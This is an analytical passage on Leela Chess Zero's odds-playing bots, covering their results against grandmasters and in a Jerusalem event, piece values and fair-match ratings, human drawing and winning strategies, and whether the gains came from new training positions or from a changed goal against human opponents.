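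The gap between knight and rook odds is clearer in a larger set of games. Kaufman later counted the rook-odds bot's blitz games since February 2025 against identified grandmasters from the world's top fifty, probably including Nakamura's. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost nine, so the humans scored about 25%. At knight odds, Nakamura and the others together scored about 5% in 96 games, a difference of roughly 300 Elo points. The comparison is rough because the groups of players were different and the team kept changing the search.

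### Queen odds in one minute

Without a queen, Leela could compete with the best players only when they had very little time. In about three months before Caruana's games, the queen-odds bot played 446 games as White against people with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000, with one minute per side and no increment. It won 338, drew 50 and lost 58.

That is a score of 81%, which corresponds to a rating lead of 256 points. Kaufman put the average opponent at about 3100, which gives the bot a performance rating of around 3350. The highest human bullet rating on Lichess was then 3351, so he suggested that Magnus Carlsen might be an even match for it. Nakamura's drawn match at bullet speed fits this estimate, although Kaufman did not report how many games they played.

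Blass doubted that the best player in normal chess would also be the best at queen odds in bullet. He would not have been surprised if a 2600-rated player did better than Carlsen, because moving the mouse quickly matters so much. With one minute and no increment, a player has an average of one second per move in a sixty-move game, and can lose on time despite having an extra queen. Kaufman wrote that even the best players needed a second minute, or an extra second per move, to score more than half the points.

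Yet the bot could also beat a grandmaster in slightly longer games. Jaan Ehlvest, who had received pawn odds from Rybka in 2007, lost 3–1 to the bot in games with three minutes per player and no increment. He was 63 and still rated 2532. He thought he had lost mainly because he moved faster than he needed to. In December 2025 Kaufman, then 78, wrote that he generally lost to the queen-odds bot in blitz but beat it in rapid games.

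### Rook odds in Jerusalem

The strictest test of rook odds took place on 29 November 2025, when 19 players played Leela at a chess club in Jerusalem at a time control of 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. The prize fund paid for draws as well as wins so that the players would take the games seriously, and the setting ruled out cheating. Kaufman reported on the event for Leela Chess Zero.

Each player played two games. In the first round, 17 players received rook odds, with Leela playing White without the a1 rook, and two lower-rated players received two-knight odds. In the second round, the first-round winners moved to knight odds and one loser moved to two-knight odds. This produced 31 games at rook odds, five at two-knight odds and two at knight odds.

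Most players used a real board and entered a move online only when they were ready. In the only serious slip at rook odds, a player entered the wrong move just as he was about to force a repetition, and the organizers scored his game as a draw. Leela played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games running at once on one graphics card, so few games lasted more than two hours.

The players at rook odds had FIDE ratings from 1900 to 2463, with two International Masters, three FIDE Masters and four national masters among them. Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five, which gave it 22 points to the humans' nine. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, so its performance rating was

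$$2166 + 400\log_{10}\frac{22}{9} \approx 2166 + 155 = 2321.$$

The 95% range runs from about 2210 to 2430. Kaufman noted that the result was good enough for an unofficial FIDE Master title.

Leela had a higher performance rating against the stronger players. Against titled players it had nine wins, five draws and three losses, a performance of 2417. Subtracting those games leaves nine wins, three draws and two losses against the others, a performance of about 2210.

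Kaufman attributed this pattern to draws by repetition. Leela plays as though every opponent is strong enough to make the match even, so it often accepts an early repetition when the opening has gone badly. He wrote that weaker players are happy to take the draw, while stronger ones play on. But in Jerusalem, titled players drew 29% of their games and untitled players drew 21%.

The players' ages may be a better explanation. Twelve of the 17 were between 12 and 23, and Kaufman thought the field was probably stronger than its ratings. If mainly the lower-rated players were underrated, Leela's performance against them would look worse than it was. The difference is also small enough to be luck.

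Kaufman wrote that Leela's wins rarely came from obvious blunders by the humans, who usually went wrong in complicated positions that a master could often have solved with enough time. Leela gradually reduced its deficit until one serious human error made the game close, then won as its opponent made further small errors.

He also checked the players' accuracy on Lichess, a percentage that falls when a move reduces the player's winning chances according to Stockfish. Nobody beat Leela with less than 97%, while some players lost with 90% to 92%. These numbers slightly overstate the difficulty of the task, because a player who is a rook ahead can make a small mistake without losing much of the advantage, and a long, easy ending raises the average.

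At knight odds Leela won both games, one of them against the highest-rated International Master. At two-knight odds it won one game, drew three and lost one, for a performance rating of 1743. One of the draws came when the computer crashed in a level position that the human would probably have gone on to lose. Three of the five games were against players aged 12 or 13, and Kaufman guessed that an adult would need a rating of about 2000 for an even match.

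### Blitz and classical results compared

Leela scored 75% in blitz at rook odds against elite grandmasters with an average rating of 2714, for a performance rating of 2909. That is 588 points above its performance rating in Jerusalem. Kaufman put the usual gap in playing strength between blitz and the speed used in Jerusalem at about 500 points, and concluded that giving odds widens the gap.

But the two groups of opponents had average ratings almost 550 points apart. If the classical figure includes only the titled players in Jerusalem, the gap is 492 points, almost exactly the usual one. The games therefore give little reason to think that odds make time more important than in normal chess.

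They again show that the developers' rule of 50 points per doubling is too low. Over sixty moves, 90'+30" gives a player 24 times as long as 3'+2", or about 4.6 doublings, so the rule predicts a gain of 229 points. The actual gap is 107 to 128 points per doubling, depending on which opponents are counted. Kaufman's estimate of 200 points for tripling the time is equivalent to 126 per doubling.

### The challenges of 2026

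The queen-for-knight bot had received little attention, so in March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat it over 30 consecutive games. Players needed a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 and had to finish within 16 hours, with Leela always playing White. In early 2024, the Leela Chess Zero project had estimated that the bot's Lichess rapid rating at these odds was only about 2250.

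The initial time limit was 3'+0", or the equivalent with an increment. In about 300 games against International Masters and a grandmaster, Leela scored over 86%. Kaufman then allowed 3'+1". Leela's losses lasted more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second per move gave a winning opponent over a minute more. By Kaufman's estimate of the value of time, that is worth about 60 Elo points.

Players of at least International Master strength went on to play more than 400 games at 3'+1". The grandmasters Hovhannes Gabuzyan and Keith Arkell did not come close to an even score. Felix Xie, an International Master, did much better with 25–32. Jeffery Xiong, an American grandmaster rated over 2700 in FIDE blitz, won the prize on 18 March with a total score of 20–14, despite losing more games than he won on his first day.

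Xiong's score does not prove that he was stronger than the bot at these odds. If they had been evenly matched, a six-point lead after 34 games would not have been very unusual. Many people tried, and the contest ended as soon as one succeeded, which also tends to make the winner look better than he is. Xiong said that his many one-minute games against the queen-odds bot had helped him.

Kaufman's report for Leela Chess Zero put the bot's performance rating at 3'+1" at about 2582 on the FIDE blitz scale and 2860 on Lichess. The rating was more than 100 points higher at the faster time controls, though most participants had gained experience in those games before playing the slower ones. Players found it fairly easy to draw, because Leela generally allowed a repetition when it was still far behind, but draws didn't help them win the prize. Leela often steered toward closed positions, where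 the human could hardly make progress without giving back some material.

Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objected that bullet and blitz games prove little because players overlook things so easily, and he wanted games of at least half an hour per player. Kaufman (2026) replied in *Queen for Knight challenge* that it was hard to attract titled players to long games for small prizes. Longer games also make cheating harder to detect. He expected the bot to perform several hundred rating points lower at long time controls, and compared a strong grandmaster playing with three minutes plus one second per move to an ordinary player rated 2200 with 30 minutes plus ten seconds per move. If he is right, many players well below grandmaster level could beat the bot in a slow game.

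The next challenge opened on 21 March, with Leela giving odds of two knights at 3'+0". A $300 prize would go to the first player with an overall plus score and at least ten wins. Kaufman thought winning it would probably take someone of Xiong's level. Kacper Drozdowski, an International Master who had scored only eight points in 30 of the faster queen-for-knight games, had just beaten the bot convincingly in test games at 3'+1". It is unclear whether anyone has won the prize, and there is no clear record of a later match or new odds network up to December 2026.

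### What a missing piece is worth

The developers published two sets of piece values for odds play, one in late 2024 for the launch of LeelaPieceOdds and one in 2025 after Jerusalem. One point in the 2024 list, from Leela Chess Zero, represents a difference of roughly 70 Elo in the bot's performance, while one point in the 2025 list is the value of a missing f-pawn.

Kaufman's older scale of engine evaluations makes a third comparison possible after a small conversion. On that scale the receiver's advantage is 0.71 if White has no f-pawn and 1.20 if Black has none. The average, 0.955, is the value of the pawn without the effect of moving first, and half the difference, 0.245, is the value of the first move. If White is the side without the knight, the knight is worth

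$$\frac{2.81 + 0.245}{0.955} \approx 3.2$$

f-pawns. The same calculation gives the other figures in the first column below.

| Missing piece | Engine evaluations, in f-pawns | 2024 list | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Bishop | | 3.5 (half of a pair) | 3.5 |
| Rook | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Queen | 8.6 | 9.0 | 8.0 |

The ratio of a rook's value to a knight's does not depend on the unit used. It was 1.53 in the 2024 list and 1.33 in the 2025 list, and it is 1.29 in the engine evaluations. The results at rook odds thus brought the developers' estimate closer to the existing engine evaluations. Kaufman concluded that rook odds are closer to knight odds than to two-knight odds.

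The conversion to Elo is less reliable. At 70 Elo per point, the three-point difference between queen odds and queen for knight should be worth 210 Elo, but the same 2024 post put it at more than 400. Kaufman's estimates after Jerusalem imply a much steeper scale for classical chess. He estimated that an even opponent would be rated 2600 at knight odds, 2400 at rook odds and about 2000 at two-knight odds. If those handicaps are worth three, four and six points, each point is worth about 200 Elo. The last estimate comes from only five games, so the constant rate may be a coincidence.

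Adding up the values of missing pieces can also mislead. Two rooks are worth as much as a queen on the 2025 list, but Kaufman wrote that Leela plays much better without its queen than without two rooks. He thought this might change once someone trained a network for two-rook odds.

A new network had already made the bot stronger at other handicaps. *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* reports that in mid-2025 the bot switched from a queen-odds network to one trained for rook odds whenever it gave several pieces but kept its queen, except when all four bishops and knights were missing. It gained about 100 Elo on average against bots that imitate humans. The handicaps themselves had not changed, so part of the Elo loss previously measured for them had come from the old network's poor play without those pieces.

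### Which ratings make a fair match

The next table gives estimates of the rating a human needs to score 50%. The ratings come from different lists, so they are not directly comparable, especially the bullet figure.

| Odds | Time control | Rating for an even match | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90'+30" | about 2600 FIDE | One game in Jerusalem and earlier results |
| Rook | 90'+30" | about 2400 FIDE | 31 games in Jerusalem |
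| Two knights | 90'+30" | about 2000 FIDE | 5 games in Jerusalem |
| Rook | 3'+2" | about 2900 FIDE | 59 games against the top fifty |
| Queen for knight | 3'+1" | about 2580 FIDE blitz | More than 400 games in the challenge |
| Queen | 1'+0" | about 3350 Lichess bullet | 446 games |

Kaufman would add about 100 points to the knight and rook figures at a time control of 45'+30", and another 100 for Chess960. His figure for rook odds is about 80 points above Leela's overall performance in Jerusalem, but close to its 2417 against the titled players. The higher figure is reasonable if many of the younger players were underrated.

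The figure for knight odds depends more on judgement. Leela performed at about 2430 against Benjamin in January 2025, before the team added search-contempt. Joshi estimates that the new search added 150 points, which would raise the figure to 2580, almost the same as Kaufman's. But that gain came from online games, most of them much faster, and the strongest opponent at knight odds in Jerusalem was an International Master who played one game. A classical match against a grandmaster rated about 2600 would be a better test.

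## How people still draw with and beat the retrained engines

Players rated hundreds of points below the level for an even match should lose almost every game against the odds bots, but a few have done better. If others could copy their plans and get the same results, that would point to a weakness in the engine. A well-played win with an extra rook would not be evidence of a weakness, because the position was winning from the start.

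### Blocked positions

Pablo Restrepo, a Colombian forum member who plays on Lichess as Catecan, had a Lichess blitz rating of 2082 in July 2025. That month he played 14 games against the rook-odds bot, 11 of them with White, and lost 11.5–2.5, with five draws and no wins. He gave the time control as three minutes plus two seconds per move, but two of the five draws he posted in Kaufman's thread on the Nakamura match were one-minute games.

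Restrepo's score is still far better than expected for his rating. The bot's blitz performance at rook odds was about 2900 on the FIDE scale, and Lichess ratings tend to be higher than FIDE ratings. Even if his 2082 rating were a FIDE rating, his expected score under the Elo formula would be about an eighth of a point from 14 games.

In all five draws, he put his pawns on c3, d4, e3 and f4 and waited for Leela to push its pawns up against them. In the second draw, at 3'+2", Leela played Black without its a8 rook. On move 6 it advanced its g-pawn to g4, which drove White's knight from f3 to h4 and closed the kingside. On move 19 it played its c-pawn to c4, which drove back a bishop and closed most of the queenside. Neither side moved a pawn after 43...a4.

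Six of Leela's eight pawns were then stuck behind a white pawn or the knight on h4. The other two, on b5 and e6, could advance only to squares where a white pawn could capture them. Restrepo used 49 of his last 62 moves to move his king between g1 and h1. Leela walked its king from f7 to a6 and tried its knights on various squares, but never broke through. The game ended by repetition on move 85, without a capture.

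Locking the pawns prevents trades, which normally helps the side that is behind, but in this game it also left Leela with nothing to attack. In one of the one-minute draws, Leela gave up a bishop for two pawns to open the queenside, but it soon began repeating moves in that game too.

Restrepo had already drawn a one-minute game at rook odds with this set-up in April, which he posted in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. He also posted a draw at queen-for-knight odds from November 2024 in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*. In that game he made 104 king moves in a row, until it was drawn because both sides had gone fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

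But the plan often fails. Restrepo lost the other nine of his 14 games, and on 7 July he lost to the queen-odds bot after starting with the same pawn moves. This time Leela kept its g-pawn on g5 instead of pushing it past White's pawns. Its capture on f4 on move 22 opened lines towards the white king, and Restrepo resigned three moves later. He had practised a great deal by then, and he reported in Kaufman's thread that he had played 8,731 games against the bot, most of them at one minute.

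Other engines have the same weakness. In 2023, Kaufman wrote that Restrepo had often drawn by tricking engines into blocking the position too much. He compared this with a game in which Nakamura lost a rook for a pawn against Torch, Chess.com's engine, but blocked the position and drew. Torch was running in a browser, apparently without a record of the earlier moves, so it may have been unable to detect the repetition.

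Restrepo's plan is therefore a repeatable but unreliable way to draw. It also gives up half a point, since a player with an extra rook should win. For Leela, drawing an objectively lost position would be a good result against a perfect opponent. It is a poor result here only because Restrepo would probably have lost if the game had continued.

### Draws by repetition

A draw by repetition is worth half a point, so an engine should accept one whenever its expected score from playing on is lower. That expected score depends on the engine's assumption about its opponent's strength. Kaufman (2025) explained in *What have you done with my achievements and triumphs* that the team designed the bots for opponents who choose a handicap and time control that give both sides roughly equal chances.

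Suppose the opening has gone badly and Leela expects to score 0.40 against such an opponent, which corresponds to being 70 Elo points behind. A repetition then gains it 0.10 points. But if the real opponent is 300 points weaker than that, Leela is in effect 230 points ahead and would score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-230/400}} \approx 0.79$$

by playing on. The draw costs it 0.29 points. Against this opponent, Leela should accept a repetition only if its expected score against an equal opponent has fallen below about 0.15.

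These draws lower Leela's performance rating against weaker players. If Leela would score 90% against an opponent by playing every game to the end, its lead is 382 Elo points. If a quarter of the games end in early repetitions instead, its score falls to 80% and its apparent lead to 241 points. Against an equal opponent, the same share of draws would leave its score at 50%.

Anyone can try for such a draw, so it is the easiest of these weaknesses to exploit. Kaufman denied that it was a deficiency. He wrote that the team wanted to win matches against very strong players, and that in a match a draw is "just like the game was never played". The team could instead have the bot maximize its score against a player 300 points weaker. The bot would then refuse draws unless its position was much worse than at the start. Kaufman did not expect to make this change before the bots had won classical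 matches against grandmasters.

Blass objected that the assumption of equal chances was wrong, because the bots won most of their games even at queen odds. He suggested starting with a cautious assumption and treating a person as weaker once the bot had a positive score against them. He also pointed out that people may repeat moves because they are short of time, in which case Leela should play on. Kaufman agreed that the bots did not yet use such information, but said the priority was to improve their play against everyone.

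The draws also distorted the bots' leaderboard, where a player with almost no wins had reached first place. One popular proposal was to ignore draws in which more than half the pieces and pawns were still on the board. None of Restrepo's five draws would have counted under this rule, because each had at most four captures.

### Prepared openings

Beating the knight-odds bot is much harder than drawing with it. ArnieChipmunk, a Candidate Master (the title below FIDE Master), is one player who has done it, and described the first wins in *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black* (2025). A second account, *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, followed a few weeks later.

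| Leela's missing piece | ArnieChipmunk's colour | How the win came about | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | Black | A reversed Sicilian | Almost 100 |
| g8 knight | White | Attack with the h-pawn | About 150 |
| g1 knight | Black | Endgame from the Center Game | Hundreds |
| b1 knight | Black | Philidor Countergambit | Several |

The win with White came from a pattern in Leela's openings. Leela often put its king's bishop on g7 and castled quickly, which takes one move fewer without a knight on g8. But that knight usually goes to f6 and guards h5, so without it White could push the h-pawn to h5 and attack the king. ArnieChipmunk began resigning on move 2 or 3 whenever the opening went another way.

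With Black, ArnieChipmunk played on only in a few openings. One was the Center Game, 1.e4 e5 2.d4 exd4 3.Qxd4, which ArnieChipmunk had written a book about. One of its lines led to an endgame in which Black gave back the extra piece for a pawn and should still have been winning. ArnieChipmunk lost the first few attempts, but gradually learned to bring the rook to the sixth rank early and to put the queenside pawns on dark squares. Leela kept following the same plan, which was not the best defence according to Stockfish. ArnieChipmunk finally won at about three in the morning, after scoring barely 1% in almost a thousand games at knight odds.

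After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.d4 f5, Leela replied 4.dxe5, and Black followed an idea of Morphy's from 1858 that begins with 6...Bc5 and sacrifices a rook for an attack on the white king. ArnieChipmunk had written an article about this opening, which has a very bad reputation in normal chess. At knight odds Leela follows ordinary opening theory more than it does at larger odds. That works well in closed positions but is risky in sharp lines where theory relies on the missing piece.

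These wins are weaker evidence of an exploit than they seem, because a player with a 1% chance of winning each game would have a 78% chance of winning at least once in 150 attempts. The overall score of 1% is also hard to interpret, since ArnieChipmunk resigned most of the later games immediately. A better test would be to play the winning lines again and see how often they work, but neither account reports a second win in the same line.

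The endgame comes closest to an exploit, because Leela repeated its moves while ArnieChipmunk improved from one attempt to the next. Blass had found something similar at queen odds in November 2024. In *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* he wrote that he knew the first seven moves of one game from earlier games, and that Leela seemed to play the same moves every time from move 4. He stopped playing the bot partly because it was too easy to prepare for.

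Kaufman replied that changes to the opening book, and perhaps to the settings and the network, would make the games less of a "memory test". He thought queen odds might need a higher temperature, which would make Leela's choice of moves more random. Such changes make a prepared line appear less often, but they do not improve Leela's play when the line does appear. Too much randomness also leads to bad openings, as happened with the first knight-odds bot in 2023.

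### The missing b1 knight

ArnieChipmunk needed far fewer attempts to win with Black when Leela lacked the b1 knight than when it lacked the g1 knight. Practice may explain this, but grandmasters have also done better against the b1 handicap. Leela's scores in the Benjamin match differed by only half a point, so the comparison needs more games:

| Engine and opponents | Score without the g1 knight | Score without the b1 knight |
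|---|---|---|
| Dragon against three grandmasters | 5 out of 12 | 2 out of 9 |
| Leela with Contempt against Navara | 2 out of 5 | 1 out of 5 |
| Retrained Leela against Benjamin | 2 out of 4 | 1.5 out of 4 |
| Total | 9 out of 21 (43%) | 4.5 out of 18 (25%) |

If the two handicaps were equally difficult, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in eight, so a real difference is plausible but not certain. The gap suggests that Leela's strength is uneven even within knight odds, the handicap its developers worked on most.

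Dragon, which had no training on odds games, showed a larger gap between the two handicaps than Leela did, so Leela's gap does not necessarily mean that it learned one handicap less well. Kaufman's explanation, that 1.e4 works less well without the b1 knight, would apply to any engine. ArnieChipmunk's second account is consistent with this explanation, since Leela seemed to choose 1.e4 even less often in games without that knight.

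### Accurate play with enough time

Careful simplification, which worked for Smerdon and Navara, still works against the retrained engine if the human has enough time. According to Leela Chess Zero, the five humans who won at rook odds in Jerusalem simplified into winning endgames. One of them had to work for a long time to win with a queen against a rook in an endgame with opposite-coloured bishops.

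No winner had an accuracy below 97% on Lichess, and the highest accuracy in a draw was 94%. To calculate this figure, Lichess first converts Stockfish's evaluation $c$, in hundredths of a pawn, into a percentage chance of winning:

$$w = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}}.$$

If a move lowers this chance by $\Delta$ percentage points, its accuracy is

$$A = 103.1668\, e^{-0.04354\,\Delta} - 3.1669.$$

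The same mistake therefore counts for less when a player is further ahead. The table applies the formulas to a mistake that costs exactly one pawn:

| Evaluation before and after | Chance of winning before and after | Accuracy of the move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to −1 | 50.0% to 40.9% | 66% |
| +3.7 to +2.7 | 79.6% to 73.0% | 74% |
| +8 to +7 | 95.0% to 92.9% | 91% |
| +15 to +14 | 99.6% to 99.4% | 99% |

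The second row starts from +3.7, the engine evaluation of rook odds on Kaufman's 2024 scale. A move with 97% accuracy there loses only about a tenth of a pawn, so the standard is strict at the start of the game. It becomes much easier to meet once the player is far ahead.

Lichess scores a whole game by averaging the scores of its moves in two ways and taking the midpoint. One average gives more weight to phases where the winning chances change a lot, and the other falls sharply after a single bad move.

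Part of the difference in accuracy between winners and losers follows from how accuracy is calculated. A player who starts a rook ahead and loses must drop from a winning chance of about 80% to almost zero. If the drop is even over 40 moves, each move loses two percentage points and has an accuracy of 91%. That is within the 90% to 92% that Kaufman found for the most accurate losers, and it fits his remark that obvious blunders were rare. An even drop from 80% to 50% over the same number of moves, which would make a draw likely, gives an accuracy of nearly 97%. Keeping the advantage itself produces a high accuracy, so the figures do not prove that a player must reach 97% to win.

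Lichess warns that its accuracy measure does not account for how hard the moves were to find. The measure can also overlook deliberately weak moves. Ansari wrote in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that he often had 99% accuracy in games he won at queen odds, even though he had played such moves to force trades. Kaufman believed that Lichess ignores positions in which one side is ahead by more than ten pawns, and he considered accuracy useful only at knight and rook odds.

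Ansari advised choosing a weaker move if it ends the opponent's counterplay, and even giving up the queen for less material if the resulting position is simple and still winning. This is ordinary good technique for a player who is far ahead, and it would work against any engine, but it is hard to do quickly. As of December 2026, no published account seems to describe an opening or plan that repeatedly beats the retrained bots. Xiong did win repeatedly at queen-for-knight odds, but he is one of the world's strongest blitz players.

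## Whether the gains came from new training positions or from a new goal

Leela improved greatly at handicap chess after its developers trained its network with pieces missing. They also changed its goal from finding the best move against an equal to finding the best practical chance against a person. The improvement seems to support the common claim that a learned system is reliable only on inputs like those in its training, but the new goal may also have contributed.

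*When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a LessWrong post from 2023, describes an amateur's games against Stockfish at odds. A later reviewer of the post suggested that Stockfish may have done poorly because it was unfamiliar with positions in which it starts without a queen, or because it played safely, as if against a perfect opponent, instead of exploiting a weak one. The reviewer had expected the wrong goal to matter more, and found it unclear whether Leela's history supported this. But Leela's trouble with missing bishops made the reviewer take the unfamiliarity explanation more seriously.

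### Two kinds of error

Both explanations can be true at once, because the error in a network's value has two parts. Let $V$ be the value that the network gives to a position. Let $v_{\text{equal}}$ be the average result Leela would really get from there against an opponent as strong as itself, and $v_{\text{human}}$ the average result against a particular person. Then

$$V - v_{\text{human}} = \left(V - v_{\text{equal}}\right) + \left(v_{\text{equal}} - v_{\text{human}}\right).$$

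Self-play trains the network to predict the results of games between equals, so $V - v_{\text{equal}}$ is its error in that prediction. Even if the network judged every position perfectly, $v_{\text{equal}} - v_{\text{human}}$ would remain, because the network would still be predicting the result against an equal rather than against a human.

At queen odds this term is very large. Against an equal opponent, the side without the queen loses practically every game, so $v_{\text{equal}}$ is about −1. The queen-odds network that Noah published as notune values the starting position at 0. If that is right for opponents like Maia 1900, an ordinary network's output of −1 is off by a full point against them, even though it is about right against an equal opponent.

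However, an engine that undervalues all its moves equally still picks the right one, so an error matters only to the extent that it varies between moves. In the earlier choice between a trap and a quiet move, the wrong goal lowers the trap's value by 0.65 if the human misses the refutation half the time, but doesn't change the quiet move's value. Misjudgements can be just as uneven, since a network that overlooks its missing king's bishop will overrate g3 but not most other moves.

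The main changes to Leela differ in which part of the error they could reduce:

| Change | Training positions | Assumed opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contempt (2023) | Unchanged | Weaker by a set number of Elo points | Strong attacks at knight odds, poor play without bishops |
| Longer PUCT search | Unchanged | Closer to an equal | Weaker play at odds |
| Search-contempt (2025) | Unchanged | Stops improving after a few visits | About 150 Elo gained against people |
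| Rook-odds network replaces queen-odds network (2025) | Different pieces missing | Imitation human in both cases | About 100 Elo gained against bots at several handicaps |
| Retraining on odds games (2024) | New | New | Just under 300 Elo gained on Lichess at knight odds |

### Changes that affected only the goal

Neither Contempt nor search-contempt changed the network. With Contempt, an ordinary network beat many strong players on Lichess at knight odds, so it must have judged most of those positions well enough to play them. The gains therefore can't all have come from new training positions. Joshi estimates that search-contempt then added about 150 points against people, again without new training.

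The effect of longer searches is even better evidence that the goal mattered. If the main problem were that the network misjudged positions, searching more nodes should help, because the search looks beyond the network's first estimate. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) measured this effect in normal chess. It counted how often Leela's evaluations disagreed for pairs of positions that must have the same value, such as those before and after a forced move. Raising the search from 400 nodes to 3,200 reduced the number of disagreements by a factor of between 3 and 6.6.

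At queen odds, however, PUCT's results got worse as the search grew from 800 to 20,000 nodes. The longer search probably corrected some misjudgements too, but it also moved Leela's forecasts closer to what would happen in a game between equals, and that harm must have outweighed the benefit of the corrections.

### Evidence of misjudged positions

The consistency checks also show that Leela misjudges some positions, whatever its goal. The table shows how often two evaluations that should agree differed by more than a given amount. Leela's evaluations range from −1 to 1, and it searched 400 nodes per position.

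| Check | Positions | Above 0.1 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 artificial ones without pawns | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Before and after Leela's recommended move | 400,000 from a game database | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Before and after a forced move | 400,000 from a game database | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Colours exchanged | 400,000 from a game database | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

The artificial positions had the highest failure rate, which fits the idea that unfamiliar positions cause more errors. But for these positions Fluri and colleagues recorded the largest difference among several versions of the board, while the other checks compared only two. With a threshold of 0.05, Leela's recommended moves in ordinary positions failed 19.5% of the time, against 20.2% for the artificial positions. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended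 a rook move that allowed a mating attack. After the move, it put Black's chances at zero. Leela's evaluations can be badly wrong even in ordinary positions, and the study does not measure how much worse they get in unfamiliar ones.

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Diversifying AI*. They studied chess puzzles that people can solve but AlphaZero often misjudges, including positions named after the mathematician Roger Penrose. In his best-known puzzle, Black has a huge material advantage but cannot use it because the pawns block the board. AlphaZero improved at the puzzles after it trained by playing itself from those positions. Both sides in self-play are equally strong, so the training changed only the positions, not the goal. The result shows that AlphaZero could learn puzzles it had practised, but not that it would handle other strange positions better.

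A second experiment partly answered this question. Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of players that shared one network, and gave all but one of them a bonus for placing their pieces differently from their teammates. The remaining player tried only to win, like AlphaZero, yet it also did better than AlphaZero on the puzzles, probably because the shared network had benefited from the wider range of positions. In normal chess, the team's best player was 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero.

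*LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* announced a switch of networks in mid-2025 that gave a similar result in odds chess. The rook-odds network did better when Leela kept its queen, and the team still used the queen-odds network for the other handicaps, so each network apparently played best at handicaps close to the one it had trained on. Both had trained against imitation humans, which makes this the best comparison of training positions in odds chess. It is still imperfect, because a fair opponent at rook odds is stronger than one at queen odds, so the imitation players probably differed in strength too.

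In October 2024, *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* reported that the first knight-odds network was also noticeably stronger than a normal network at rook and queen odds, which the team had not expected. Kaufman thought it had "learned to play odds chess well in general", and expected special training at queen odds to add perhaps another 100 points. Knight-odds games contain few positions in which only one side has a queen, because players usually trade queens for each other, so the improvement at queen odds probably came from a general ability to play from behind against a person.

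### Why the retraining gain is hard to divide

Retraining produced the largest gain in the table, just under 300 points, but it introduced unfamiliar positions and a fallible opponent together. The training games that Marcogio9 described were played at knight odds against an imitation human. Either change, or both, could explain the gain and the contrast between Navara's result and Liang's.

The queen-odds network needs the SwapColors option to play Black well, whereas ordinary Leela's evaluations hardly changed when Fluri and colleagues swapped the colours. This difference also does not show whether the gains came from new training positions or a new goal, because the queen-odds network's training games tied each colour to both a set of pieces and a type of player.

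Leela's style shows that the new goal did affect its play. Lichess describes a game in which Leela retreats a knight to avoid a trade, although the retreat makes its position objectively worse and an opponent of its own strength would probably punish it. Leela also chooses odd pawn structures that people have little experience with. A network that had only become better at judging best play would not choose such moves, but these examples don't show how many of the 300 points the moves are worth.

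The team's tests also emphasize human mistakes. Kaufman decides which new networks to use mainly by playing them against networks that play like humans. By December 2025, two other team members had trained networks that failed to beat those already in use. The team might never have chosen a network for the bots if it judged odds positions more accurately but set fewer traps.

### The missing experiments

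Two of the four possible combinations of starting position and opponent are missing:

| Start of the training games | Opponent of equal strength | Imitation human |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces present | Ordinary Leela | Missing |
| Pieces missing | Missing | Odds networks |

If someone trained the two missing networks from the same original, with the same number of games, all four could play at knight odds against the same human-like opponents. Using the same search and opening book for every network would also rule out differences in search or openings as causes. About 400 games per network, far fewer than the 400,000 or more that the team now generates to train a single network, would measure a difference to within roughly 50 Elo points.

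The network in the lower left would be the most informative, because it would learn odds positions without learning about human mistakes. But ordinary knight-odds games would be poor training material. The side without the knight would lose nearly all of them, as in Komodo's games against itself, so the network would learn little except that this side loses. One solution is to remove the same pieces from both sides. Without bishops, for example, equal players would still produce wins, draws and losses, and the network could learn how to place its pawns.

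The network in the upper right has the opposite problem, because Leela would win almost every game against an opponent that imitates human play. Its training games could instead start from middlegame positions in which one side has just lost a piece. Such positions already occur in ordinary self-play.

A match against Stockfish at odds would also help, since Stockfish does not fall for the traps that catch people. If an odds network scored better than ordinary Leela there, it must have learned more than how to exploit human mistakes. A small handicap such as the exchange would be best, because at knight odds both networks would lose nearly every game to full-strength Stockfish. Kaufman believed in July 2025 that the odds bots' lead over normal engines was smaller against traditional engines but still clear, though he gave no figures.

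Researchers could also run the forced-move check on positions with missing pieces, which requires neither human opponents nor a stronger engine to supply the right answer. If the original network failed much more often without bishops than without knights, that would directly support the developers' account of the problem. Both sides should again lack the same pieces, because when one side is hopelessly behind, two very different positions can both have values close to −1.

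### Odds networks in normal chess

If the odds networks have traded sound play for traps, they should also be weaker than ordinary Leela in normal chess. In May 2025 Kaufman was "pretty sure" that the knight-odds network, with suitable settings, would beat any human in every game of normal chess, except perhaps for one draw in many thousands of games. No published match seems to have tested this.

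Noah's warning against using the queen-odds network for normal chess is consistent with what Kaufman wrote, because they were writing about different networks. A network can also play well enough to beat people without evaluating positions accurately enough for analysis. The best engines are so far ahead of the best humans that an odds network could lose several hundred Elo points in normal chess and still beat them in nearly every game.

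A match between an odds network and the ordinary network it came from would therefore be more informative than games against people. If the odds network were much weaker, that would mean retraining had reduced its strength, either by tuning it to human mistakes or by erasing some of what it had learned about normal chess. The knight-odds network was not available for download when Kaufman wrote, but the queen-odds network was, so people outside the team could have run this test with that one.

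### Training on mistakes as a defence against attack

AlphaZero's improvement at the puzzles gives some support to Joshi's plan to use search-contempt to find misjudged positions during self-play. Joshi compares the method to an engine attacking its own errors, and suggests that training on such positions could also make a network less vulnerable to attacks like the ones Wang, Gleave and colleagues used against superhuman Go programs in 2023.

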